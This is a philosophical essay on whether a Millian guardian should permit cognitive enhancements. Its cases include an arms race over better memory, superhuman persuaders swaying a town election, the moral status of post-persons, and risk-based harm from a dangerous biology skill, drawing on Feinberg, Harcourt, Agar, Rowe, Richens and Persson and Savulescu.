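In the model, the right tax on each upgrade is 50, because the graduate's upgrade always lowers her rival's expected result by 50, from 50 to 0 if he has not upgraded and from 70 + *b* to 20 + *b* if he has. With the tax, her gain from upgrading falls from 20 + *b* to *b* − 30, which is positive only when *b* is more than 30. The tax therefore stops the upgrades that are useful only for the race and allows the others. If outsiders gain *t* from each upgrade, the tax should be 50 − *t*, which becomes a subsidy when *t* is more than 50.

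A ban would also stop the candidate for whom *b* is 60. A human government could not easily exempt her, because it has no way to measure how much she would benefit from a better memory. Under a tax, she shows what it is worth to her by paying. This advantage of a tax shrinks under a guardian that already knows everybody's *b*, but a tax would still leave the decision with her.

But real candidates are not equally wealthy. A charge that deters a poor graduate may not deter a rich one, who would pay it and take the post. Mill made the same complaint about taxes on alcohol, writing that every increase in cost "is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the new price. He thought that a tax meant only to discourage drinking could be justified only if a ban could be. If that is right, the guardian must still decide whether the enhancement harms the rival, even if it only charges for it. Where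 the rival has suffered only a loss, the guardian has no more right to charge the graduate for the enhancement than to forbid it. The candidates could still agree on a charge among themselves and share the money among those who abstain.

Taxes and bans may also save less than the model implies. Shermer quotes the economist Donald Boudreaux's warning that if governments made incomes more equal, people would compete harder over looks, power and athletic ability. Candidates who could not buy better memories might buy more coaching, or a drug that let them study through the night. Before restricting an upgrade, it would be sensible to hold a secret ballot of the candidates to test whether they really see it as a burden. Henderson proposed a similar test in his review for the Cato Institute. He challenged the claim that higher taxes would take nothing the rich cared about by proposing to let the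 rich, and only the rich, vote on the tax.

### Competition and what people value

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the worry about arms races much further in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that unchecked competition could select against what people value. This could happen without anyone wanting it, just as bull elk evolved forty-pound antlers without choosing them, because bulls with small antlers left fewer descendants.

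People who could redesign their own minds might go the same way much faster. Suppose some workers remove their taste for music, friendship and idle afternoons so that they can work longer, and others copy whoever is most successful. If one worker in a hundred has made the change, and each round of copying multiplies the odds that a worker has made it by 1.05, about half of workers will have made it after 95 rounds. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small but persistent advantage is enough to spread the change.

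This race would be more dangerous than the one for legal posts. Two candidates who have each spent 30 on useless memories still regret it and would vote to stop the next race, but workers who have lost all interest in friendship may not miss it and would have no reason to vote for its return. An agreement like the one Mill described would have to come early, while most people still wanted what they stood to lose.

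Competition may not lead in this direction, though. Shermer answers the argument about antlers by saying that elk are flourishing, and that a burdensome display can be useful because only a healthy animal can bear it. If Miller is right about art and music, competition helped create some of the things it now seems to threaten. Its effect on enhanced people would depend on what they compete for and who judges the winners.

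If the danger is real, a guardian that enforced only the harm principle could still reduce it. Selection of this kind is most destructive when the losers die out or lose everything they have. By protecting everyone's life and property, the guardian would let people keep their idle afternoons, even if they became much poorer than their neighbours. It could also enforce agreements among people who wanted to keep certain traits. It could not forbid an adult to give up music, because she wrongs nobody by losing interest in it. If nearly everyone freely made the same choice, the guardian would have to let music disappear.

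## Damage to shared institutions and to the standing of the unenhanced

The memory case has an identifiable victim, the candidate who lost his post. The persuasion case may not, because any damage is to the town's elections, which belong to everybody. One gifted talker is unlikely to damage them much, but a hundred might.

Feinberg called damage that builds up in this way *accumulative harm*. Kernohan (1995) explains in *Rights against Polluters* that many people's actions together cause such a harm, although no single person's action would be enough. For example, no one car emits enough exhaust to hurt anybody, but the fumes from many cars can reach an unhealthy level.

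Such harms do not easily meet Feinberg's requirement that a harm must wrong somebody. A factory owner who poisons a well violates the villagers' rights. But when ten thousand drivers foul the air, it is hard to find one whose own exhaust violated anyone's rights. Kernohan concludes that the language of rights works for pollution from a single source but fails for pollution that is public and accumulative. One response is to say that people have a claim to breathable air against the drivers as a group. An individual driver then does wrong by emitting more than a fair share, but somebody has to decide what a fair share is.

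### How many persuaders an election can stand

A town election makes the problem easier to see. In this invented example, the town has 100,000 voters and its ruling party has governed badly. Left to themselves, 60,000 people would vote the party out and 40,000 would keep it. The councillor must meet people to read their faces, so in one campaign he can win over only 1,000 of them, including 600 who would have voted against the party. If *n* persuaders all work for the ruling party, the number of votes against it is

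60,000 − 600*n*

The party loses with one persuader, when 59,400 people vote against it, and with sixteen, when 50,400 do. With seventeen, only 49,800 vote against it and it stays in office. The voters can no longer remove a bad government, although no persuader could have caused this alone.

The result depends heavily on whom the persuaders work for. If they divide equally between the two sides, the opposition loses 600 votes and gains 400 for each pair, so the vote against the party falls by only 100 per persuader. The party still loses if there are fewer than a hundred persuaders. Once there are a hundred, they have reached every voter and the election is tied. Rivalry among persuaders can therefore protect an election for a long time, though once they have reached every voter, nothing the government did in office affects the result. A court could fail much sooner, because a lawsuit has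 only two sides and the richer one may be able to hire a persuader when the other can't.

Responsibility for the seventeen-persuader result is hard to assign. If exactly seventeen are at work, each of them makes the difference, since the party would lose if any one stopped, but if there are twenty, none does, because nineteen are still enough. In cases like this, the outcome is bad if enough people act, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference. The philosopher Kagan (2011) describes such cases as an apparent problem even for people who judge acts purely by their results.

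People who cannot count the other persuaders can still reason about chances. An applicant who is equally likely to be anywhere from the first persuader to the thirtieth has a one-in-thirty chance of being the one who tips an election for 100,000 people, which is a serious risk. The guardian, however, can count them, so it knows that the seventeenth applicant will tip the election and the third will not.

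### Whom to block

Whether the guardian may stop the third applicant depends on how it reads Mill. *On Liberty* permits interference to prevent harm, and *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* distinguishes two interpretations. Brown argued in 1972 that society may interfere only with conduct that is itself harmful, which means the guardian must leave the third applicant alone. Lyons argued in 1979 that society may also interfere with harmless conduct, such as a refusal to help someone, if interfering prevents harm. The guardian could then stop the applicant, but it could also silence the ruling party's best unenhanced speaker, so Lyons's reading needs some further limit.

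Blocking only the seventeenth applicant would interfere least, but he is asking for no more than the previous sixteen received. A cut-off would also give those sixteen a monopoly on the upgrade. If they all favoured the same party, the guardian would protect this election but leave a small group with more influence over every later one than any newcomer could obtain.

Mill offers a better starting point. He thought society could require everyone to bear a share, "to be fixed on some equitable principle", of the sacrifices needed to defend its members from injury. The election still works as long as persuaders control no more than about 16,000 votes. Sixteen people who could each sway 1,000 voters would reach that limit, as would 160 who could each sway 100, so an equal rule could offer a weaker upgrade to more people. The town could also draw lots for the full upgrade and let the winners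 keep it for a single campaign. A total ban would treat everyone equally too, but if only three people want the upgrade, it would deny it to them and protect nobody.

Often it would be better to change the election than to block anyone's enhancement. The councillor's advantage comes from watching his listeners, so the town could have candidates make their case in writing, or leave two weeks between the last public meeting and the vote. If such measures halved the number of people each persuader could win over, the election could withstand 33 persuaders instead of 16. Voters might also get upgrades that help them notice when somebody is trying to manipulate them. This would be somewhat wasteful, like an arms race, but being hard to manipulate is useful outside elections too.

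The guardian can wait longer for people to adapt if they could recover from a failure. A town that keeps a bad government for one extra term can tighten its rules and vote the government out at the next election. If the government could use the extra term to abolish elections, the town might never get that chance, and the guardian would have to act before the seventeenth persuader started work.

### Barring the upgraded from office

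Mill's example of the drunken policeman suggests another approach, since the man's drunkenness is an offence only because of his public duty. The town could likewise let the councillor have his upgrade if he gives up his seat. He could still use it to negotiate the release of hostages from a bank or persuade smokers to quit.

Keeping an enhanced person out of certain roles is usually a lighter restriction than barring the upgrade, since it applies only where the danger is. The restriction also has to match the ability. There is no reason to keep a judge with perfect recall off the bench, because recall makes her a better judge, but a superhuman persuader would be dangerous on a jury, where the eleven other jurors are supposed to make up their own minds.

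Barring the councillor from office wouldn't end his influence, because he could still have dinner with his successor every week. Extending the rule to canvassing and lobbying would limit his influence further, but a rule that eliminated it would forbid him to talk politics with his friends. A bar would also override voters who know exactly how he is enhanced and want him anyway. The town might do better to let him keep his seat but address the council only in writing.

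### Social rights and the drink trade

Restrictions like these rest on the claim that someone's conduct damages an institution, and people have used such claims to justify almost anything. The temperance campaigner whom Mill attacked in *On Liberty* complained of disorder and taxes, but he also said that the drink trade violated his rights by "weakening and demoralising society", which he said owed him help and company. If that argument works against the drink trade, it is hard to see why it wouldn't work against the councillor.

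Mill gave two answers in his fourth chapter. One was that the campaigner had misdescribed the conduct he wanted to stop. Prohibition was aimed at the buyer, and drinking, unlike selling drink, is an individual act. This answer does little to protect the councillor, because trying to change how other people vote is clearly a social act.

Mill also answered that a right to everyone else's good behaviour has no limit. Each claimant would set his own standard of "moral, intellectual, and even physical perfection", and freedom of speech would not survive, because voicing an opinion that somebody considers harmful would violate his social rights. Under a guardian that accepted this doctrine, people might lose the freedom to enhance themselves, and their neighbours could also demand that they accept enhancements.

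In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (1999), the American legal scholar Harcourt argues that something like this has since happened to the harm principle itself. His opening example is also about alcohol. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted under a 1933 law to close their bars and liquor shops. Supporters of the closures talked about house prices, children and the quality of life, and did not call drinking immoral. People could still drink at home.

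Harcourt finds the same change in arguments about pornography, prostitution, drugs and begging. As mayor of New York, Rudolph Giuliani defended a crackdown on minor disorder by placing graffiti and murder on the same "continuum". On the other side, campaigners who had once called marijuana use a victimless crime began to say that the war on drugs did more harm than the drugs. Harcourt argues that when both sides can point to real harm, the harm principle no longer rules anything out, because it tests only whether there is harm and gives no guidance on comparing one harm with another. He notes that Feinberg excluded minor harms and discussed how to account for probability and aggregation, but left the final comparison to the legislator's "own fallible judgment".

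One of Harcourt's cases is especially close to the councillor's. In 1985, the American judge Frank Easterbrook struck down an Indianapolis ordinance against pornography. He accepted that pornography harmed women, but said the harm only showed its power as speech, which the Constitution protects. The councillor could defend himself in the same way, since nobody would want to stop him if his speeches had no effect.

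Harcourt is right that people now claim harm too easily, but that is a reason to demand more from those who make such claims. Edwards points out in *Harm Principles* that the literature contains many harm principles and that many objections affect only some of them. A principle that any plausible story about harm can satisfy does collapse in the way Harcourt describes. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call the underlying difficulty the "scope problem" in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*. The definition of harm has to be narrow enough to keep the principle liberal without excluding real harms.

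Anyone who alleges damage to an institution can reasonably be asked to name the people who will lose something and say why they are entitled to it. In the town, each voter has a claim to an election that can remove a bad government, whereas the temperance campaigner had no comparable claim to a society of sober people. Whoever alleges the damage should also describe a mechanism that evidence could disprove. By testing how many voters each persuader sways, someone can check whether seventeen of them would keep the party in office, but it is unclear what would count against the claim that drink demoralises society. Even if the mechanism is real, the proposed restriction has to prevent the damage, do so better than milder measures such as a fortnight's delay, and do less harm than it prevents.

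*Erasing traumatic memories* argues that individual choice should have limits because very widespread memory erasure could endanger the preconditions of autonomy. It could be right. If most victims of assault erased the memory before a trial, courts would have too few witnesses to convict anyone, and later victims would lose protection they are entitled to. Requiring victims to record their testimony first would deal with that problem and leave them free to forget. A broader worry, that a forgetful society would be shallower, does not meet the standard above for limiting choice.

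Mill thought society should tolerate the "constructive injury" that a person does to it without breaching any specific public duty or perceptibly hurting any particular person but himself. He called this an inconvenience "which society can afford to bear". The first few persuaders probably do only this kind of injury. But Mill's argument depends on society being able to bear the injury, and a town that can no longer change its government has suffered more than an inconvenience.

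### The farm and the city

Barring persuaders from office takes political rights away from some adults because of what their minds can do. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether enhancement could lead to similar treatment of everyone who remained unenhanced. His chapter in *Human Enhancement*, quoted at length in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, starts by observing that people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities manage well on some farms and do not seem slow to themselves. When they move to a city, they become incompetent, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Others then supervise them and take away some of their rights to keep them safe.

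Wikler starts from the premise that society may restrict the liberties of adults who cannot manage safely, in order to protect them. Whether adults can manage depends on their surroundings as well as their minds. A cognitively enhanced majority would arrange those surroundings to suit itself, and people of ordinary intelligence would then be unable to manage. Wikler concludes that the enhanced would be within their rights to restrict these people's liberties.

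Most liberals accept some version of the opening premise. Mill did not extend his principle to people who need others to take care of them, and few people object when a court appoints someone to manage the savings of a man with advanced dementia. But such restrictions should cover only the decisions a person is unable to make. A woman who can't follow the enhanced world's financial system might need help with her pension, but that wouldn't justify taking away her vote or choosing her friends for her.

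It is also hard to deny that competence depends on surroundings. A capable medieval farmer would be helpless in a modern airport.

The weakest step in the argument is the prediction that an enhanced majority would leave ordinary people unable to cope. People who could design a tax system too complex for ordinary people to understand could also design a simple form for paying the tax, just as nearly everyone today can use a telephone that they could not build. Wikler replies that nobody believes in a natural right to self-determination that rules out every arrangement disadvantageous to the less talented. That is true, since such a right would make city life impossible. But people might still have a right against some arrangements, such as one that makes millions of adults into wards when a slightly less convenient one would not.

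*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* also rejects Wikler's conclusion. It accepts that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict the liberties of the incompetent for their own good, but defends the liberties of the cognitively normal against an enhanced majority. Mill's test supports this, because ordinary people can still respond to persuasion after their neighbours are enhanced. The enhanced could advise them but not make them wards. Overcoming Bias calls the question a test case for paternalists, saying that those who think superior minds justify ruling others should ask whether they would accept the rule of enhanced minds.

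Even if Wikler's prediction came true, no single upgrade would be to blame, because one very clever person does not make institutions too complex for everyone else. The danger would build up across many upgrades, as it does across many persuaders, so the same remedies are available. The guardian could leave upgrades alone while people required banks, courts and councils to keep a version of their procedures that everybody can use.

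### Whether enhanced people would count for more

People can lose some liberties and still matter as much as anyone else, as a delirious patient does. A more drastic worry is that the enhanced would have a higher *moral status*, meaning they would count for more in their own right, as most people think a human counts for more than a sheep. It might then be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for the sake of the enhanced.

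Allen Buchanan replies that moral status has a threshold which ordinary people already meet. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out this reply in detail before attacking it. Unlike wealth, which grows with every extra pound, being a person on Buchanan's account depends on having the capacity to reason about what to do and to hold others and oneself accountable. Using that capacity better does not raise a person's status. A brilliant judge therefore counts for no more than a slow-witted porter, and a drug that made the porter far cleverer than the judge would produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status.

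Douglas thinks this reply fails, and Agar borrows a distinction from him that helps to explain why. Above a *strong* threshold, no improvement changes status. Above a *weak* one, moderate improvements do not change it, but much larger ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Two students who differ a good deal may both belong in the intermediate class, but that is not evidence that the school lacks an advanced one. Similarly, the judge and the porter would be equals under either kind of threshold, so the equality of existing people does not establish the strong kind, which Buchanan needs.

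Douglas also expects radical enhancement to do more than improve existing abilities, and thinks it could make entirely new feats possible (cited in Terrill, 2021, *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*). This strengthens the case against Buchanan, because the familiar differences in status seem to depend on new kinds of ability, such as the ability to suffer, which separates a sheep from a rock, or to give reasons, which separates a person from a sheep.

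Another objection is that people already have rights that nobody may violate, so the enhanced could not have stronger protection. Agar answers with an argument from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. Most people think it could be right to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear power station to save a whole town, so people's protection is very strong but not absolute. Enhanced people could therefore have stronger protection. For example, if it were permissible to sacrifice one ordinary person to save 10,000 others, it might be permissible to sacrifice an enhanced person only to save 100,000.

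These arguments leave room for a higher status without showing that there is one. Agar argues by induction that one is likely. On his account, rocks, sentient animals and persons have three different statuses, and practical reasoning has no upper limit, so a fourth status probably exists somewhere above the human range. Three statuses are a small sample, as Agar admits, and the beings at the top of the ranking drew it up. When Buchanan asks what the fourth status would consist in, Agar replies that anyone who properly understood the criteria would already meet them. That may be so, but people could defend any claim to indescribable superiority in the same way.

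Terrill argues that if full moral status is the highest there is, the arrival of beings with a higher status than ordinary persons would reduce ordinary persons to partial status. But he defines these beings as having that higher status, so his argument assumes what Buchanan denies. The direction of any change is also disputed, as *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower a person's moral status.

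Equal moral status would not guarantee equal treatment. In *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, Douglas (2012) discusses a view that David DeGrazia tentatively defends, on which all sentient beings have the same status but those with more or stronger interests are owed more. A rescuer should then normally save a human before a dog because of the human's interests, not because the human has higher status. By the same reasoning, a rescuer might have to save someone with a thousand rich years ahead of her before someone with forty ordinary ones, even though the two have equal status.

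### Greater liability as a harm

Suppose that Buchanan is wrong and some enhanced people would have a higher status. Agar believes creating such "post-persons" would be wrong even if they always behaved morally. They could permissibly sacrifice ordinary people in emergencies, and he thinks they could also do so merely to gain large benefits, as medical researchers now use monkeys. The ordinary people sacrificed would have a complaint against whoever created the post-persons, but not against the post-persons themselves.

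Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, calls this greater liability to permissible harm a "meta-harm". He argues that it would not necessarily make creating post-persons wrong, though he does not deny that it could happen.

Agar inferred from the fate of rhesus monkeys that ordinary people would end up worse off overall. Douglas objects that humans often treat monkeys wrongly, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat ordinary people only as morality permits. The proper comparison is with monkeys in a world where humans always treated them rightly. If morality required humans to make up for any harm they did, those monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without humans.

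Douglas adds that even an uncompensated harm can be outweighed. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives, and it is not clear that the observer should leave them out. The case for post-persons is stronger if they start out as ordinary people, because those people also benefit from the change.

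Compensation and outweighing have different consequences under the harm principle. If post-persons fully compensate an ordinary woman for a setback, she is no worse off overall. If the value of their lives merely outweighs her setback, she is still worse off, because their happiness doesn't benefit her. If the setback also wrongs her, the guardian would have grounds to consider intervening, though it might decide that the drawbacks of intervening are too great.

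Whether the enhancer wrongs the unenhanced person is harder to settle. When a very sick patient joins the queue for a liver transplant, the people behind her wait longer and one of them may die, but she does not wrong them by being ill. A man who deliberately damaged his own liver to move up the queue would wrong the people he overtook, even if the surgeon who treated him first was following a fair rule. Someone who enhanced himself to gain a stronger claim on other people's lives would be like that man. The case is less clear if he only wanted to think better, since he chose the change but not for the sake of the priority.

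Agar's argument is also somewhat weaker when people enhance themselves. He says nobody has a duty to create post-persons, so people can avoid having to meet post-persons' needs by not creating them. That works for beings who do not yet exist, but blocking an adult who wants to change her own mind takes away a freedom she already has.

The definition of harm poses the greatest danger for the guardian. If it became permissible for post-persons to sacrifice ordinary people, the sacrifice would count as a loss and not a harm, and the guardian would have to allow it. It could avoid this by giving the same basic rights to every adult who meets Mill's test, however clever others become. The arguments for a higher status are too weak to justify anything less, and the people best placed to improve them would be the ones who stood to gain. Terrill makes the related practical point that the problem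 may be reason enough to strengthen the protections of beings with lower status.

With those rights in place, one person's upgrade would not make it permissible to experiment on her neighbours, so the guardian could not block the upgrade on that ground. But enhanced people could follow every rule and still cause the political exclusion that Douglas lists as a harm, by building institutions that nobody else understood. If ordinary adults have a right to take part in governing themselves, the people who make government more complicated owe them a way to keep taking part.

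## Risk of harm from dangerous capabilities

The retired teacher in the biology case hasn't taken anyone's job or influenced anyone's vote. If the guardian lets her have the skill of a whole laboratory, she will most likely spend some years looking for a cure for her brother and never hurt anyone. The argument against her upgrade rests on a small chance that she, or somebody who learns from her, will one day cause an epidemic.

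Mill let society consider interfering when there is "a definite risk of damage", so the guardian need not wait for people to die. But that phrase does not settle how large the risk must be, or whether exposing people to a risk already harms them. If it does, the teacher would harm everyone on earth as soon as she had her upgrade, however kindly she behaved afterwards. If it does not, the guardian would be blocking her to prevent deaths that would probably never happen anyway.

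### Whether a risk is itself a harm

In *Is Risk a Harm?*, the legal scholar Claire Finkelstein (2003) argues that risk is itself a harm. She holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that anyone who imposes such a risk on them damages that interest. People also prefer not to risk injury, and she counts thwarting this preference as a setback.

In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe answers with an example. Beth has wired a gun to a lottery machine containing twenty balls, and the gun will shoot Adam if ball number 13 comes out. Adam never finds out. Rowe asks when the risk harms him. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine, and no chance is involved once a ball has come out, so the risk could harm him only while the balls are tumbling. But suppose someone looking after Adam's interests can predict the machine perfectly and knows that number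 13 will stay inside. They would pay nothing to remove the risk, so it is hard to see which of Adam's interests the risk sets back.

Beth still wrongs Adam, as Rowe accepts. Like Feinberg's trespasser who leaves no trace, she commits a wrong without causing a setback.

The argument assumes that somebody could in principle predict the draw. If the outcome were open until the ball dropped, nobody could have the knowledge that makes the risk look harmless. A defender of Finkelstein might say that ordinary people can't predict lottery machines and sensibly pay to avoid such risks. Rowe replies that the risk then consists in somebody's imperfect knowledge, and one person's belief cannot by itself set back another's interests. Most writers agree with his conclusion. Yan Kai Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, defends a view like Finkelstein's, based on what people desire, but describes it as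 widely unpopular. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that if torts and crimes require harm, imposing a risk, in the sense of a statistical frequency, should be neither.

Rowe's position, that a probability matters only as evidence about a harm that may come later, also suits the guardian better. If every unwanted risk were a setback, anyone who drove to work would set back the interests of everyone on the pavement. A guardian that could foresee everyone's future would not need probabilities, since it could block the few people who were going to cause an epidemic and leave the rest alone. The teacher risks interference only because the guardian cannot tell whether she is one of those few.

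Knowing about a risk can also cause harm. Rowe accepts that fear and anxiety can be harms, though distinct from the risk that causes them. If the teacher's neighbours heard about her new skill and stopped using trains, their lives would be worse. But the guardian should be slow to block her for that reason, because frightened people could then veto any upgrade.

### A sliding scale

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg held that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify interference, so he set no single threshold for risk. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is serious because it amounts to one expected death, while a one-in-ten chance of a broken window hardly matters.

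Feinberg also weighed the risk against the value of the conduct, both to the person and to everyone else. An ambulance driver who runs a red light may endanger pedestrians as much as a bored teenager who does the same, but only the ambulance driver has a good enough reason. The teacher also has a good reason, whereas someone who wanted the same skill just to win a pub quiz would have a far weaker claim, even though the danger would be much the same.

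### Putting harm into a formula

To use this scale, the guardian needs a way to work out how much harm to expect from an act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, offer one that builds on the counterfactual baseline. They compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some *default action*, such as giving a patient no treatment. In slightly simplified notation, the harm is

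*h* = Σ P(*y′*) × max{0, U(*y′*) − U(*y*)}

Here *y* is the actual outcome, *y′* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person. P(*y′*) is the probability of *y′* given everything known about the case, including what actually happened. For each *y′*, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off, or zero if they would not have been, and multiplies it by P(*y′*). It then adds up the results. Averaging *h* over an act's possible outcomes gives a way to judge the act in advance.

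Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent, so someone looking only at outcomes could not choose between them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have survived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, while that of the first is zero. Richens and colleagues note that doctors prefer the first.

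They also show that an act's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the total improvement over the default. Both treatments raise the chance of survival by 0.3, but the second has a 0.4 chance of saving the patient and a 0.1 chance of killing them. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than failing to help can multiply the harm by 1 + λ, where λ is the *harm aversion*. Any λ above zero favours the first treatment.

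The simple formula gives bad answers in some cases. Suppose two people with the teacher's skill start deadly epidemics a day apart, and either epidemic would have killed the same people. Without the first epidemic, the victims would have died in the second, so by the formula the first did almost no harm. In a world with a billion such people, an attacker could excuse a great deal of harm by arguing that somebody else would have caused it.

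Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a stranger version, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death. In the same way, the second epidemic did not kill the victims of the first, so the person responsible for the first epidemic cannot use the second as an excuse.

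Richens and colleagues also offer a more elaborate version of their definition, which measures harm along particular causal paths and gives the right answer about Batman. Beckers and colleagues reply that it doesn't explain how to choose the paths, so users can choose them to get the result they want. They also object to using a default action. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction, doing so may itself be the default, and the act then doesn't count as harm under the formula. Their own definition compares the outcome with a default level of wellbeing instead. An act harms someone only if it leaves them below that level and causes a worse outcome in place of a better one.

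This helps with cases like the torn-up cheque. When Batman decides against giving Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is no worse off than the default, because he had no reason to expect any clubs. If Batman had given him a set every season for years, the default might be different. Beckers and colleagues call this flexibility an advantage, and accept that reasonable people will disagree about the default. The guardian therefore still needs a theory of what people are entitled to, as Raz argued, because the formula cannot replace one. In the biology case, at least, the default is not in dispute, because everyone is entitled not to be killed by a deliberate epidemic.

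The guardian also has to judge an upgrade before anyone has it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) addresses a similar problem with software that advises experts. It defines harm as cases where experts made a correct prediction on their own but would have made a wrong one with the software. Under certain assumptions, data about past decisions can be used to estimate the average harm, or at least bounds on it, but no comparable data exist for individuals with the skills of a whole laboratory.

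### Why greater knowledge might be dangerous

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer is perilous unless they also become morally better. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five steps of their argument, which are roughly these:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, increasingly enables small groups and even individuals to harm millions.
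3. Even if only a tiny fraction of people are immoral enough to want to do so, a huge population is bound to include some of them unless humanity improves morally.
4. Moral enhancement on the necessary scale is not possible now and is unlikely to be possible soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement arrives.

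Harris calls the opening claim "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had cited a gunman who killed 32 people at an American university in 2007, and said that hardly anyone gets the chance to save that many people in the same few minutes. Harris replies with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Vaccines have saved far more lives.

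Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that they never denied such rescues. They argue that most people with a car could kill several pedestrians on any day, but a rescuer has to be in the right place when many lives are already in danger. They compare a life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand, so removing one can bring it down. Harris had mentioned smallpox, and they point out that the campaign to eradicate it took ten years and had to reach every country.

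They have the stronger case, though one of their arguments is weak. They concede that many people in rich countries could save more than a thousand lives by giving to charity, but say the donors cannot take all the credit because other people built the charities. The same reasoning would apply to a gunman, who didn't build his gun. In any case, the guardian needs to know whether defences will keep up with new ways of doing harm, not who deserves the credit, and the ease of driving into a crowd is little evidence about that. Harris hopes that enhanced scientists would produce a vaccine in time.

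Harris also objects that wickedness is only part of the danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have "global village idiots". Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they meant that moral improvement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. The teacher's good character, for example, does not protect anyone from her mistakes. Harris adds that cognitive enhancement might make people less careless, so the same upgrade could lower the risk from carelessness while raising the risk from wickedness.

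The main dispute is about what to do. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, takes the argument to imply that people should slow science down until they understand moral enhancement. She thinks slowing it down would be self-defeating, because nobody will discover biological means of moral enhancement without more science. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, develop the same worry from Harris's complaint that delay would lead to deaths.

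Fenton also thinks that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits. They had compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 2 per cent chance of a small gain and a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. She replies that the gain is small only for people whose lives are already good, and that people who live with disease or failed harvests could gain enormously. She adds that staying out of the lottery isn't safe either, because cleverer scientists might prevent some other catastrophe, such as climate change.

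Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They had said that progress made things worse in one respect, not overall, and they ask why people cannot pursue cognitive and moral enhancement at the same time. In later work they went further and suggested that technological development has been for the worse overall since people acquired the means to end all worthwhile life on earth, as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They still want research to continue, because moral enhancement depends on it.

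A guardian that judges each request separately can avoid part of this dilemma. Most of the benefits Fenton describes could come from better memory, concentration and reasoning, while the worst dangers come from a few particular skills. The guardian could therefore allow the law graduate's upgrade and refuse the teacher's. This works less well for very general upgrades, since someone clever enough could learn biology from books. It may also be hard to separate mental enhancement from moral enhancement. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, mentions an argument by Adam Carter and Emma Gordon that the two are too closely connected to be assessed separately.

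### A billion biologists

To illustrate the biology case with invented figures, suppose that a billion people, nearly all of them well-meaning, have the teacher's skill, and that each has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of causing a catastrophe, whether on purpose or by accident. On average, there will be one catastrophe a year. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 63 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for Yudkowsky's deck of cards. If each catastrophe kills ten million people, each person with the skill imposes 0.01 expected deaths a year, or 0.5 over fifty years.

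Driving offers a rough comparison. Suppose 200 million drivers are involved in 40,000 deaths a year, which is close to the American figures. That is 0.0002 deaths per driver per year, so a holder of the biology skill would be about fifty times as dangerous. The true ratio is higher, since many of the dead are the drivers themselves. Society lets people drive, but it makes them pass a test and takes away their licences if they drive badly.

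The comparison depends entirely on the one-in-a-billion estimate. If the real chance were a hundred times smaller, the teacher would be less dangerous than an ordinary driver. Researchers have only begun to measure how much a tool adds to someone's practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks. A guardian that could give people the skill directly would be offering far stronger help than those models did.

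### Restricting people who will never do harm

In any one year, nearly all of the billion people will do nothing wrong. Each of them could fairly complain that the guardian restricts them for what somebody else might do.

They could add that the risk they impose on any particular person is too small to be worth avoiding. In a world of eight billion people, 0.01 expected deaths a year means that each person has about a one-in-800-billion chance of dying because of the teacher. But if a billion people each imposed that risk, everyone would have a one-in-800 chance of dying this way each year, and a nearly one-in-ten chance over an 80-year life. A guardian that looked at each pair of people separately would miss this combined risk, because it would find no single risk large enough to object to.

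Beckers and colleagues, however, doubt that summing individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is always the right way to assess harm to many people. Ten million deaths at once might also be worse than ten million separate ones, since hospitals and governments could collapse. That would be a reason to give the catastrophe more weight than the sum of the individual harms.

The biology case also differs from the town election. The third persuader did no damage unless many others followed, but the teacher imposes 0.01 expected deaths a year whether she is the only person with her skill or one of a billion. If that is too much, the guardian may block her even if nobody else applies. Other applicants don't make her more dangerous if the risk is acceptable in return for what she might discover.

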